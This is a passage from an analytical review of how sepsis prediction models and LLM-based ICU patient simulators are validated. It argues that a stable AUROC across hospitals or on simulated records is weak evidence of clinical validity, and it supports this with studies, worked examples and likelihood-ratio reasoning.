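The largest test of version 2 so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026. It covered 227,091 encounters between August 2023 and March 2025, of which 7,401 (3.3%) met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Michigan and Oregon each contributed one large academic hospital, Emory contributed six academic and community hospitals in Atlanta, and MetroHealth contributed one hospital in Cleveland that serves many poorer patients. The table uses the thresholds that flag 60% of septic patients at some point before onset.

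| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV, by encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
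| Alerts per case that began within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

This time the outside results agree with the developer's, as Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. But every health system had adjusted version 2 to its own past patients before switching it on, so the study doesn't test how well one fixed model performs across health systems. The researchers say they can't tell how the unadjusted model would have performed.

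Version 1 is a cleaner test of moving a model between hospitals, because it used the same coefficients everywhere and ran silently on the same patients as version 2. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV from 7% to 14%. All four systems used the same written labelling rule, so the 0.19 spread in AUROC must come mostly from differences in patients, measurement and treatment. Version 2's AUROC varied by 0.10, and it outperformed version 1 at every site. Local adjustment may have helped, but version 2 is also a different kind of model with different inputs.

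(The rule as printed reverses the usual time limits for cultures and antibiotics, as in the paper by Desautels and colleagues, but this doesn't affect comparisons between the four sites.)

AUROCs were highest at the sites where most sepsis began in the emergency department. The researchers suggest that version 2 detects infections from outside the hospital more easily than those caught during a stay. But these sites also had more short visits by patients without sepsis, who are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, 17 hours in Michigan and a day in Oregon. The study doesn't report separate AUROCs for emergency patients and inpatients, and four sites are too few to separate the two explanations.

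A higher AUROC didn't guarantee more reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. With Oregon's share of septic patients, MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of nearly 50%. The thresholds differed even more. A score of 20 would have set off an alert in Michigan but was far below the threshold at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or hardly any.

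Hospitals differ in how quickly they run blood counts, and this affected which patients were included. Version 2 needs a blood count in the first hour, so the researchers excluded patients without one. This removed 30% of septic encounters in Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting those encounters as missed lowers sensitivity at the chosen thresholds from 60% to 42% in Michigan and from 60% to 54% at Emory.

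The alert burden was high at every hospital, with at least 21 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Most alerts came soon after admission. Silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced the total, but the remaining alerts were no more accurate.

Excluding scores recorded after the clinicians' first order made little difference to the AUROC at any site, but the warning time varied. Correctly flagged patients crossed the threshold a median of 7.1 hours before the first order in Michigan, 3.4 in Oregon, 3.2 at MetroHealth and 1.4 at Emory. In Oregon, a quarter of these patients had no lead time.

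The alerts may have prompted some of these orders. The researchers think this is unlikely to have had a large effect on the sepsis labels, because the share of patients with sepsis didn't change after the switch and staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1. This is a fair argument about the number of labels but a weaker one about their timing, since an alert could bring an order forward by an hour without changing how many patients get the label.

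### A higher AUROC with eleven variables missing

*SepsisLens* reports an AUROC of 0.939 on MIMIC-IV, its main dataset, and 0.973 on intensive-care patients from a private hospital, where 11 of its 31 input variables were unavailable. It would be surprising if the model really performed better at a new hospital without those inputs.

The researchers trained a new model on 27,169 of the private hospital's own admissions and tested it on 5,823 others. The result shows that their design can work with fewer variables, but it doesn't show that a model trained in Boston would work elsewhere. The AUPRC was 0.40, compared with 0.47 on MIMIC-IV.

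It is unclear why the AUROC was so high. The researchers took sensible precautions against leakage, and nothing in the paper suggests that any occurred. They excluded every hour from onset on, used only training data to scale the measurements, and kept the organ-failure labels out of the inputs. But the paper doesn't specify how the researchers determined the onset of sepsis in each dataset, so readers can't check whether the private hospital's label follows the same rule as Boston's. The private hospital's organ-failure labels, which the researchers used as an extra training signal, were incomplete. Its patients may also be easier to rank.

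The study's other results show how much a dataset's construction can matter. The AUROC was about 0.99 on MIMIC-III, yet that dataset comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. All the tested models did unusually well on MIMIC-III, which the researchers attribute to its patients and to how they had defined sepsis there. On eICU the AUROC was 0.948, in a sample with exactly four non-septic patients for each septic one. The researchers advise against treating the MIMIC-III or private-hospital results as evidence that the model is ready for use.

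Two further experiments would make the 0.973 easier to interpret. Applying the Boston model to the private hospital without retraining would measure how well it transfers, though some of its inputs would be missing. Retraining it on MIMIC-IV with only the 20 shared variables would show how much the other 11 contribute.

### One formula in 125 hospitals

Most external validations cover a handful of hospitals, too few to show how much results typically vary. Meirman, Rokach and colleagues (2026), in *COMBIO*, calculated an AUROC for each of 125 hospitals in eICU. Their method condenses a model into a short formula based on routine blood tests. For sepsis, the formula is 1 / (lymphocyte percentage × albumin² × haemoglobin), so patients with low values get high scores. They derived this formula and a second one, for death in hospital, from MIMIC-IV and applied both to eICU without changes.

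| | Sepsis | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC in MIMIC-IV | 0.781 | 0.773 |
| AUROC in eICU, all patients together | 0.708 | 0.698 |
| Hospitals with their own AUROC | 125 | 112 |
| Median AUROC of these hospitals | 0.721 | 0.703 |
| Middle half of these hospitals | 0.693–0.745 | 0.674–0.725 |
| Calibration slope, MIMIC-IV and eICU | 0.98 and 0.70 | 1.05 and 0.69 |

The sepsis label here is a diagnosis code, not Sepsis-3, and the task is to identify hospital stays that carry the code, not to warn of sepsis hours ahead. The figures therefore can't be compared directly with those for early-warning models, but they still show how much a fixed formula's performance varies between hospitals. After allowing for chance, Meirman and colleagues estimate that AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.03 between hospitals. If the true values follow a bell curve, about 95% of hospitals have an AUROC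 between 0.66 and 0.78. A developer who tested the formula at only one hospital could report either a mediocre result or one as good as in Boston.

Calibration also worsened. The slope in eICU was 0.70 rather than the ideal 1, which means that the predicted risks were too extreme. If the formula gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the actual ratio in eICU is about five.

The AUROC for sepsis fell from 0.781 to 0.708, and the AUROC for death fell by about as much and varied between hospitals almost as widely. Hospitals have little room to disagree about whether a patient died, so differences in patients and care seem to be enough to produce a fall of this size. Hospitals also code sepsis differently, which may still contribute to the fall for sepsis.

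The researchers also tested a formula for predicting death in the opposite direction. It was derived from eICU and had an AUROC of 0.729 on other eICU patients, but 0.771 on the Boston patients in MIMIC-IV. The Boston data include admissions from the whole hospital, whereas eICU contains only intensive-care patients, who are more alike. The formulas also work only for patients who have had all the necessary blood tests, and doctors may order some of these, such as albumin, mainly for sicker patients. In the main sepsis comparison, only 28,858 of the 130,634 MIMIC-IV test admissions had every required result, and 13.5% of these had a sepsis code, compared with 5.1% of all admissions. The Boston patients were probably easier to rank by risk. If so, part of the fall in AUROC from Boston to eICU reflects a harder test rather than a failure of the formula.

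## Why is a stable AUROC weak evidence of clinical validity?

When a model's AUROC is about the same in two hospitals, researchers often conclude that it detects sepsis reliably. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. In hospital A, the model separates patients with a sepsis label from the rest, with an AUROC of, say, 0.875.
2. In hospital B, it separates them equally well.
3. Therefore, its warnings reliably identify patients who have or are developing sepsis, early enough to inform their care.

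Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about labels and rankings, while the conclusion is about an illness and the usefulness of warnings. We would also have to assume that the label matches the illness, that the model relies on signs clinicians haven't already acted on, and that a good ranking produces alerts worth answering. A second AUROC often tests none of these assumptions. The same assumptions are needed if simulated patients replace hospital B.

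### The same rule labels both hospitals

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026), a paper on research methods for large AI models, distinguishes external validity (whether a result holds in other populations) from construct validity (whether it holds under other ways of measuring the same thing). Testing a sepsis model in a second hospital changes the population. But if the same program computes the labels there, the measurement method doesn't change, so the test provides little evidence about whether the label measures sepsis.

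Hospitals that use the same labelling rule also share its errors. If two hospitals' programs assume a baseline SOFA score of zero, for example, both count a model as correct when it flags patients with old kidney damage. A model that has only learned the rule would also have a stable AUROC, and Hagmann and colleagues expect such models to perform perfectly on "similarly constructed test data".

The same problem occurs outside medicine. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes a British system for detecting welfare fraud. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the government department used any inaccuracy in a claim as a proxy, including honest mistakes. A model that found inaccurate claims equally well in every region could have a stable AUROC without being good at finding fraud in any of them.

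Sepsis-3 labels are probably a fairly good stand-in for sepsis. In the two Swedish chart reviews, doctors confirmed about nine in ten of them, so a model that ranks labelled patients well will usually rank septic patients fairly well too. The chart reviews are therefore a good reason to take a high AUROC seriously, and finding the same AUROC in a second hospital adds little to that reason. The reviews don't show whether a model can identify septic patients before their doctors do.

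### A model that follows clinicians can be stable too

Yang and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a model that has a perfect AUROC but raises its alerts too late. At hour 1, a doctor, whose suspicions are always right, suspects a disease and orders a test. At hour 2, the model raises an alert based on the order, and at hour 8 the record shows the disease. The AUROC is 1, and the alert comes six hours before the recorded event but an hour after the doctor's order. The AUROC would be 1 at any hospital with equally perceptive doctors.

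Real doctors are less reliable, and in a second example Yang and colleagues let the doctors' reliability vary. One group correctly judges whether a patient is ill 90% of the time, and another does so 60% of the time. Half of each group's patients are ill. A model that uses only the doctors' orders would have an AUROC of 0.90 among the first group's patients and 0.60 among the second's. Testing the model in a hospital staffed only by the second group would reveal its dependence on the doctors. But its AUROC would be 0.75 in every hospital with an equal mix of the two groups.

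There is some evidence that clinicians' actions mean similar things in many hospitals. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' charge-based models predicted deaths well across 973 hospitals. The researchers chose their test patients at random, presumably from the same hospitals as the training patients, so the study doesn't show that the models would work in a new hospital. The general models also did worse on heart-attack patients than models trained only on such patients, and the researchers suggest that the same action can mean different things in different contexts.

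Checks for leakage won't reveal that a model depends on orders. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends shuffling the labels and repeating the whole analysis, since performance that stays well above chance points to a flaw in the procedure. A model that uses culture orders would pass this check because the orders would no longer predict the shuffled labels, and the AUROC would fall to about 0.5.

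### Shortcuts that survive a change of hospital

In machine learning, a model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't what researchers wanted it to detect. External validation can catch shortcuts because they often fail in new places. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied a case in which external validation caught only some of them.

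DeGrave and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, copying the methods of recently published models. In one dataset, the images of infected patients came from scientific publications and other online sources, and the remaining images came from a single US hospital. The networks could therefore use any difference in how the two sources produced their images to predict COVID-19. They used the markers that label the left or right side of the body, and how patients were positioned. When the researchers swapped the markers between two images, the predictions shifted accordingly.

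On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. But patient positioning also differed between infected and uninfected patients in the Spanish data, so the networks could still use it as a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of disease, and that external testing alone may not be enough to detect a model that relies on shortcuts.

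Whether a new hospital exposes a shortcut depends on how it differs from the old one. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes two kinds of difference, diversity shift and correlation shift. In a diversity shift, the new data contain kinds of cases that the training data lacked, such as much older patients. In a correlation shift, a misleading link between an input and the label changes or reverses. A shortcut can keep working under a diversity shift, so testing for shortcuts requires a correlation shift. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, many popular datasets for testing models under new conditions contain no harmful correlation shift, so a good result on them doesn't show that a model avoids shortcuts.

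Comparisons between hospitals can have the same limitation. Two American hospitals may treat patients of very different ages and incomes while their doctors order cultures and lactate tests in much the same circumstances. Medicare's SEP-1 measure encourages similar ordering by holding US hospitals to the same bundle of care.

### The same AUROC with very different alerts

The simplest possible model of this kind would output 1 if someone has ordered a culture and 0 otherwise. In this example, it flags 90% of the patients labelled septic in both hospitals (some cultures come too late to count) and leaves 85% of the others unflagged. Its AUROC is the average of these two rates, 0.875. The hospitals differ only in how common sepsis is. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in each.

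| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Share labelled septic | 10% | 2% |
| Septic patients flagged | 90 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Other patients flagged | 135 of 900 | 147 of 980 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| PPV | 40% | 11% |

Eight of every nine alerts are false in hospital B, compared with three of every five in hospital A, even though this model generalises perfectly by the usual standard of a stable AUROC. Doctors also learn nothing new from an alert in either hospital, because one of them has just ordered the culture.

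Sensitivity and specificity can also change while AUROC stays the same. If the model flagged only 80% of septic patients in hospital B but left 95% of the others unflagged, the AUROC would again be 0.875. Nurses would get fewer false alerts, but the model would miss twice as many septic patients. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm, which AUROC doesn't measure.

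A model that outputs a risk rather than a yes or no can also become miscalibrated without any change in its AUROC. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) demonstrates with constructed data that changing the scores while preserving their order leaves the AUROC the same but can make calibration much worse. Suppose a model outputs each patient's true risk in hospital A but the square of that risk in hospital B. In hospital B, a patient with a true risk of 30% gets a score of 0.09, and one with a true risk of 10% gets 0.01. The order is the same, and so is the AUROC. But if both hospitals alert at a score of 0.10, hospital A alerts at a true risk of 10% and hospital B only at about 32%.

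In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain this weakness by saying that AUROC measures how well a model would perform after perfect recalibration, but a hospital has to use the scores it gets.

Some models' calibration has worsened while their AUROC stayed stable, although the best-documented cases concern conditions other than sepsis. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) discusses EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Over the same period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so by the end the model overestimated the risk by a factor of 2.7. Several models for kidney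 injury in US veterans' hospitals also kept an AUROC of around 0.75 between 2003 and 2012 while increasingly overestimating the risk.

AUROC is still a reasonable measure of ranking. In their guidance on performance measures, Van Calster and colleagues recommend always reporting it, along with a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness.

### How far stability should change one's mind

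Passing a test supports a claim only to the extent that the claim would probably have failed the test if it were false. Coston takes this idea, known as severe testing, from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. For a sepsis model, we compare the probability that a valid model would have a stable AUROC with the probability that an invalid one would. The ratio of the two is called the likelihood ratio.

The numbers here are illustrative, as nobody has measured them. Suppose that 30 of 100 published models are clinically valid and the other 70 only reproduce the label. Suppose also that a valid model has a 0.8 probability of keeping a stable AUROC at a new hospital. Its AUROC can drop if the patients there are more alike and therefore harder to rank. For a model that only reproduces the label, the probability of a stable AUROC is 0.7.

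| | Valid | Only reproduces the label |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 30 | 70 |
| Stable AUROC | 24 | 49 |
| Unstable AUROC | 6 | 21 |

Of the 73 stable models, 24 are valid, so a successful external validation raises the probability that a model is valid from 30% to 33%. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and a test with a ratio of 1 would be worthless.

The likelihood ratio could even be below 1. How hard patients are to diagnose doesn't affect a model that reproduces the Sepsis-3 rule exactly, so its AUROC might well be more stable than a valid model's. If such a model had a 0.9 probability of a stable AUROC, observing a stable AUROC would lower the probability of validity to 28%.

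Repeating the test helps less than one might hope because the results usually aren't independent. If they were, five stable results with a likelihood ratio of 1.14 each would raise the 30% to about 46%. But if a model keeps its AUROC in a second hospital because the same program computes the labels there, it will probably keep it in a third, fourth and fifth for the same reason.

### What a stable AUROC does establish

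External validation is good at finding overfitting to one hospital, which the example above leaves out. An overfitted model has learned quirks of that hospital's patients or records that don't exist elsewhere. *A Permutation Method to Assess Heterogeneity in External Validation* calls a model reproducible if it works on new patients from the same population, and transportable if it also works on patients from different but related populations. Testing on held-back patients from the same hospital can show only reproducibility.

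Suppose that of the 100 models, 30 are valid, 40 only reproduce the label, and 30 have overfitted to one hospital. Each overfitted model has only a 0.1 probability of a stable AUROC. The stable models then include 24 valid ones, 28 that only reproduce the label, and 3 overfitted ones, so 44% of the 55 are valid, up from 30% of all the models. But 28 of the 31 stable models that aren't valid only reproduce the label. After a successful external validation, nearly all the remaining doubt is therefore about the label, and more validation of the same kind won't do much to reduce it.

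Testing a model at many sites also gives more reassurance than testing it at a single second site. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues say that good discrimination and calibration that differ little across tens of varied locations would be "an important and reassuring finding", but would not guarantee that the model will work in the next hospital.

A fall in AUROC means that something relevant has changed, and a hospital should find out what before relying on the alerts. The cause may not be a flaw in the model, though. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) cautions that when the test data differ from the patients a model is meant for, a poor result may reflect the data and a good one may be due to chance. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues cite a study of 104 heart disease models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64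 in external validation. Adjusting for differences in patients' characteristics raised it to 0.68, which suggests that about a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more like one another.

Chance matters because some researchers declare a model validated if the 95% confidence interval of the new AUROC includes the original value. This test is more lenient in smaller studies, because fewer patients give a wider interval. Suppose a model's AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.75. With 20 septic patients among 1,000, the interval around the new value would be roughly 0.63 to 0.87, so the model would count as validated. With 500 septic patients among 25,000, the interval would be about 0.73 to 0.78, and the model would fail. Van Calster and colleagues say that such criteria lack scientific underpinning and cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases.

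### When stability is stronger evidence

A stable AUROC is stronger evidence if the two hospitals differ in the practice that a shortcut would depend on. Suppose a third hospital takes cultures from everyone with a fever, and so cultures 95% of septic patients and half of the others. The one-bit culture model's AUROC falls from 0.875 to (0.95 + 0.50)/2 = 0.725. The AUROC of a model that relied on patients' physiology would not fall for this reason, as long as antibiotic practice, and therefore the labels, were much the same as at the first two hospitals.

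In the example with 30 valid models and 70 that reproduce the label, suppose a change in practice like this cut an invalid model's chance of a stable AUROC from 0.7 to 0.2. A stable result would then raise the probability of validity from 30% to 63%, or to 56% if the change also cut a valid model's chance from 0.8 to 0.6. Either way, a stable AUROC at one hospital chosen for its different habits would be stronger evidence of validity than stable AUROCs at five similar hospitals.

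Researchers can also create such a contrast within a single hospital by comparing patients whom staff treated alike. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on scanner and order priority, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. For sepsis, they could compare each septic patient with patients without sepsis who had the same orders at the same point in their stay. The culture model's AUROC would then be exactly 0.5, because both patients in every pair would have the same score. A useful model would lose some AUROC too, because orders also reflect how ill patients are.

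Testing a model against a different label can be as informative as testing it at a different hospital. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats it as evidence of validity if a result holds under different plausible assumptions about how the stand-in relates to the real target. But the labels need to have different weaknesses. Sepsis-3 and ASE both require antibiotics, so a model that does well on both may still be following doctors' decisions. Daily judgements by senior doctors, like those Schamoni and colleagues collected in Mannheim, are more independent of the Sepsis-3 rule but still depend on what the doctors already suspect.

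Coston proposes testing directly whether a model predicts the wrong thing. Psychologists expect a questionnaire for depression to predict depression better than it predicts anxiety, a property called discriminant validity. Coston's test applies this to algorithms by comparing a model's prediction errors for one or more acceptable targets with its errors for an unacceptable one, after recalibrating the scores for each. The model passes only if the data show that it predicts every acceptable target better than the unacceptable one.

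In a sepsis study, the acceptable targets could be several sepsis labels, including one from chart review, and the unacceptable target could be a culture order in the next six hours. A model that predicted culture orders as well as it predicted sepsis would be hard to call a sepsis detector. But failing the test wouldn't prove that the model doesn't detect sepsis, because Coston's procedure can miss real differences and septic patients tend to get cultures.

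A model can also have a stable overall AUROC while failing for some groups of patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on new data, but that this correlation can result from averaging over very different cases. They developed a method for finding subsets where the correlation does not hold. For an early-warning model, an obvious subset to check is septic patients for whom nobody had yet ordered a test. They may be too few to affect the overall AUROC much.

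## What does a stable AUROC on simulated patients show?

Researchers can also test a model on simulated patients. A simulator can produce the record a patient might have had under a different treatment, which data from another hospital cannot provide. But if researchers compute the sepsis labels from the simulated values, a stable AUROC shows little more than that the simulated records resemble real ones as a group. The simulator could still be wrong about every individual patient and about the effects of every treatment.

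### How Organ-Agents simulates a patient

*Organ-Agents* (Chang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator of intensive-care patients built from language models. It divides the body into nine systems, such as the cardiovascular, renal and immune systems, each with its own language-model agent. Each agent receives a text prompt containing the patient's age, weight, medical history, recent measurements and drugs, and outputs its system's next values with a confidence for each. A separate agent selects measurements from other systems that might improve the forecast, and another corrects low-confidence values. The simulator uses its output as the next input and continues for up to 12 hours.

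The researchers developed it on MIMIC-IV, with 7,134 sepsis patients and 7,895 controls, and held back 30% of them. They counted a patient as septic if clinicians suspected an infection and the SOFA score was at least 2, which in effect assumes a baseline score of zero.

The researchers then simulated counterfactual trajectories, the courses patients might have taken under a treatment they didn't get. Some of the sepsis patients had received intravenous fluids within an hour of diagnosis, and others three to six hours after it. The researchers simulated late fluids for the first group and early fluids for the second. How they simulated the change in timing is unclear, because their list of simulated variables and drugs includes antibiotics and vasopressors but not intravenous fluids.

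### Seven classifiers

Chang and colleagues trained seven classifiers on real records and tested them on real, generated and counterfactual records to check whether the simulated records kept the patterns that matter for early warning. The best-documented result is for a GRU, a neural network that reads measurements in time order. Its AUROC was 0.92 on real records, 0.91 on generated records and 0.89 on counterfactual records. A multilayer perceptron, a simpler neural network, fell from 0.90 to 0.86. Naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent of one another within each class, fell from 0.82 to 0.75.

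The researchers conclude that the simulated records have "semantic fidelity" to real data and remain clinically coherent when assessed with a classifier. They accurately describe a limit of the test: "Our objective is not to validate the factual correctness of each counterfactual outcome". But they also suggest that clinicians could use the counterfactuals to explore how other treatments might have changed a patient's course, a use the AUROCs don't support.

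### Where the simulated labels came from

Nobody can observe whether a simulated patient has sepsis, so Chang and colleagues re-applied the Sepsis-3 criteria to the generated and counterfactual records. The organ half of the criteria is mostly straightforward, since the simulator outputs platelets, bilirubin, creatinine and blood pressure. (The lung score also needs the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air, which isn't among the listed variables.)

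The infection half is harder, because a simulated patient has no doctor to suspect anything. The methods don't explain how the researchers assigned suspicion of infection, and the list of simulated variables contains no cultures. There are at least three possibilities, and each would give the AUROC a different meaning:

- They copied the suspicion from the real patient's record. With a SOFA threshold of 2, which most intensive-care patients reach, the label would then be mostly the real patient's label. A stable AUROC would show that the simulated values still distinguish patients with a suspected infection from the rest.
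- They inferred it from antibiotics. The label would then depend on whether the antibiotics in the simulated record came from the real one or from the simulator.
- They left it out and used the SOFA score alone. The classifier would then only have to reproduce a score computed from the values it receives.

The counterfactual AUROC requires negatives, but every patient in the fluid experiment had sepsis. The negatives could be patients whose simulated values no longer met the criteria, or controls that the researchers added, but the paper doesn't specify which. The change in fluids also comes after the diagnosis. A warning issued before sepsis began would use data from before that change, so it would be the same whether the fluids came early or late.

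A label computed from simulated values can't show that those values are wrong. Suppose a patient with a suspected infection has a creatinine that stays at 1.0 mg/dL, but the simulator wrongly raises it to 2.4, which is worth 2 SOFA points. The program labels the simulated patient septic, the classifier gives a high score because of the high creatinine, and this counts as a success in the AUROC.

### A simulator that swaps patients

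A thought experiment shows how large such errors can be without affecting the AUROC. Imagine a simulator that does no simulating. When asked about one patient, it returns the complete record of another real patient, including any cultures and antibiotics, and it uses each record exactly once. Here is the result for four patients:

| Patient | Real score and label | Record returned | Simulated score and label |
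|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, sepsis | C's | 0.6, no sepsis |
| B | 0.4, sepsis | D's | 0.1, no sepsis |
| C | 0.6, no sepsis | A's | 0.9, sepsis |
| D | 0.1, no sepsis | B's | 0.4, sepsis |

On the real records, the positives (0.9 and 0.4) score higher than the negatives (0.6 and 0.1) in three of four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The simulated records give the same four scores with the same four labels, so the AUROC is again 0.75, even though the simulator has the wrong sepsis status for all four patients.

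This holds for any number of patients. Let xᵢ be patient i's record, f the classifier and g the labelling rule. The AUROC depends only on the collection of pairs (f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ)). Swapping records changes which patient each pair belongs to but not the collection, so the AUROC stays the same. With the mix of patients in Organ-Agents, swapping records at random would give about half the patients the wrong label.

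The proof requires the label to come entirely from the returned record. If Chang and colleagues copied the suspicion of infection from the original patient, a random swap of the other data would probably lower the AUROC. But a simulator could still swap records among patients with a suspected infection, and among those without one, without changing the AUROC. Such a swap could give a patient who is about to recover the record of one who is about to die.

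An even simpler simulator could keep the AUROC stable on counterfactual records. It would return each patient's real record, whatever fluid treatment the researchers asked about. Its AUROC would match the AUROC on the same patients' real records, even though it implies that the timing of fluids never makes a difference. A correct simulator might produce a lower AUROC. If early fluids prevented organ failure in some of the sickest patients, the remaining septic patients would be milder cases, which are harder to rank above non-septic patients.

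### What the test can detect

The test detects some bad simulators. If Organ-Agents had produced blood pressures unrelated to heart rate, or had made every patient too close to the average, classifiers trained on real patients would probably have performed poorly. The drop for naive Bayes suggests that the counterfactual records differ from real ones, and Chang and colleagues attribute it to that method's sensitivity to such differences.

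Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, called this design "train on real, test on synthetic". They warned that the score doesn't fall when a generator loses variety. A generator could produce only one typical septic patient and one typical healthy patient, and a decent classifier would still have an AUROC of 1. They therefore preferred to train a classifier on synthetic records and test it on real ones.

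The reverse test can also miss problems with synthetic data. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) compared the two tests on predictions of death in eICU. For one generator, models trained on synthetic data lost only 0.003 in performance on real patients, while models trained on real data were off by 0.019 on synthetic patients. Using both tests is therefore better than using either alone, but the patient-swapping simulator would pass both because its records are real.

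A more direct test of realism is to train a classifier to tell simulated records from real ones. The best possible AUROC is then 0.5, which means the classifier can't distinguish them. In *ICare-DT*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) used this test on records to which they had added artificial treatment effects. An early version of their generator scored 0.9999, mainly because it wrote a new creatinine value every hour, whereas real records repeat the previous value in 97% of hours. After they corrected the timing of measurements, the score fell to 0.572. They still consider passing the test weak evidence of realism, because in a related dataset it did not detect that they had raised every heart rate by 15 beats per minute.

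### What the paper's other checks add

Chang and colleagues also compared simulated values with what happened to the same patient. The median squared error was below 0.16 in every system. The patient-swapping simulator would fail this check, so the check is better evidence about individuals than the AUROCs are. But the researchers don't compare their errors with those from repeating each patient's last value. That baseline can be hard to beat because they carried old laboratory results forward in half-hour steps, so many values don't change.

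The researchers measured the same kind of error on 22,689 patients in two hospitals in Tianjin, China. Errors rose by 20% to 30% for the cardiovascular, respiratory and nervous systems and by less for the others. This is useful evidence that the forecasts partly carry over to new hospitals. The researchers didn't report the classifiers' AUROCs or any counterfactuals for the Tianjin patients.

They also tested sequences of events, such as a fall in blood pressure followed by a rise in creatinine. The simulator reproduced 79% to 86% of the events in the right order, typically within two hours of the real time. But they chose patients who had gone through at least three of a sequence's five to seven events, so the result doesn't show how often the simulator predicts such a decline in patients who stay well.

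Fifteen intensive-care physicians each rated 30 simulated patients on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.9 for realism and 3.7 for how well the measurements fitted together. Doctors can spot impossible combinations of measurements that an average error hides. But the paper doesn't mention having them rate real records for comparison, so we can't tell whether 3.9 is close to what a real patient would get. A high realism rating also wouldn't show that a simulation matches a particular patient, because another patient's real record could look entirely realistic too.

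The comparison with matched groups comes closest to testing the counterfactuals. The researchers took patients who had received fluids late, simulated early fluids for them, and compared the results with similar patients who had actually received fluids early. They also did the reverse. The average errors were between 0.16 and 0.32, and scores on APACHE II, a measure of illness severity, hardly differed. From this they infer "strong counterfactual simulation capabilities".

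That conclusion is too strong, for two reasons. First, doctors give fluids early for a reason, such as very low blood pressure, and matching can account only for reasons that are in the data. Second, the matched patients may have fared much the same regardless of when they received fluids, in which case the simulator that ignores treatment would also pass. The researchers could check this by comparing the late group's real records with those of the matched early group. If the differences were as small as the simulator's errors, the simulation would have added nothing.

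### Testing the counterfactuals themselves

*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) describes a simulated outcome as a "model-based substitute" for the true counterfactual, which nobody observes. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) show that even an infinite number of records of ordinary care isn't enough to certify a simulator's counterfactuals without further assumptions, such as that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. But the records can be used to show that some simulators are wrong.

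Suppose 80 of 100 similar patients received a certain dose, and their average heart rate an hour later was 100. Nobody knows what the other 20 patients' heart rates would have been on that dose, but if each must lie between 60 and 140, the average for all 100 patients must lie between 92 and 108. A simulator that gives an average of 115 is therefore wrong, whatever the doctors' reasons for choosing the dose, while one that gives 100 could still be right or wrong.

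Cornish and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator based on physiological equations, using data from 11,677 Sepsis-3 patients in MIMIC-III who received various doses of fluids and vasopressors. They found errors in ten quantities, including consistent underestimates of chloride and overestimates of sodium. In one pair of comparisons, the test rejected the simulated bicarbonate values that were closer to the observed averages and did not reject the others, which shows that a close match to real data can be misleading.

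Another option is to simulate treatments whose effects are already known. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simulator trained on 127,332 intensive-care patients. The simulator matched the best of 144 conventional models at predicting 19 clinical outcomes (average AUROC 0.836 against 0.834), and its records closely resembled real ones. In a test that would catch swapped patients, a simulated day overlapped about twice as much with the patient's own real day as with another patient's.

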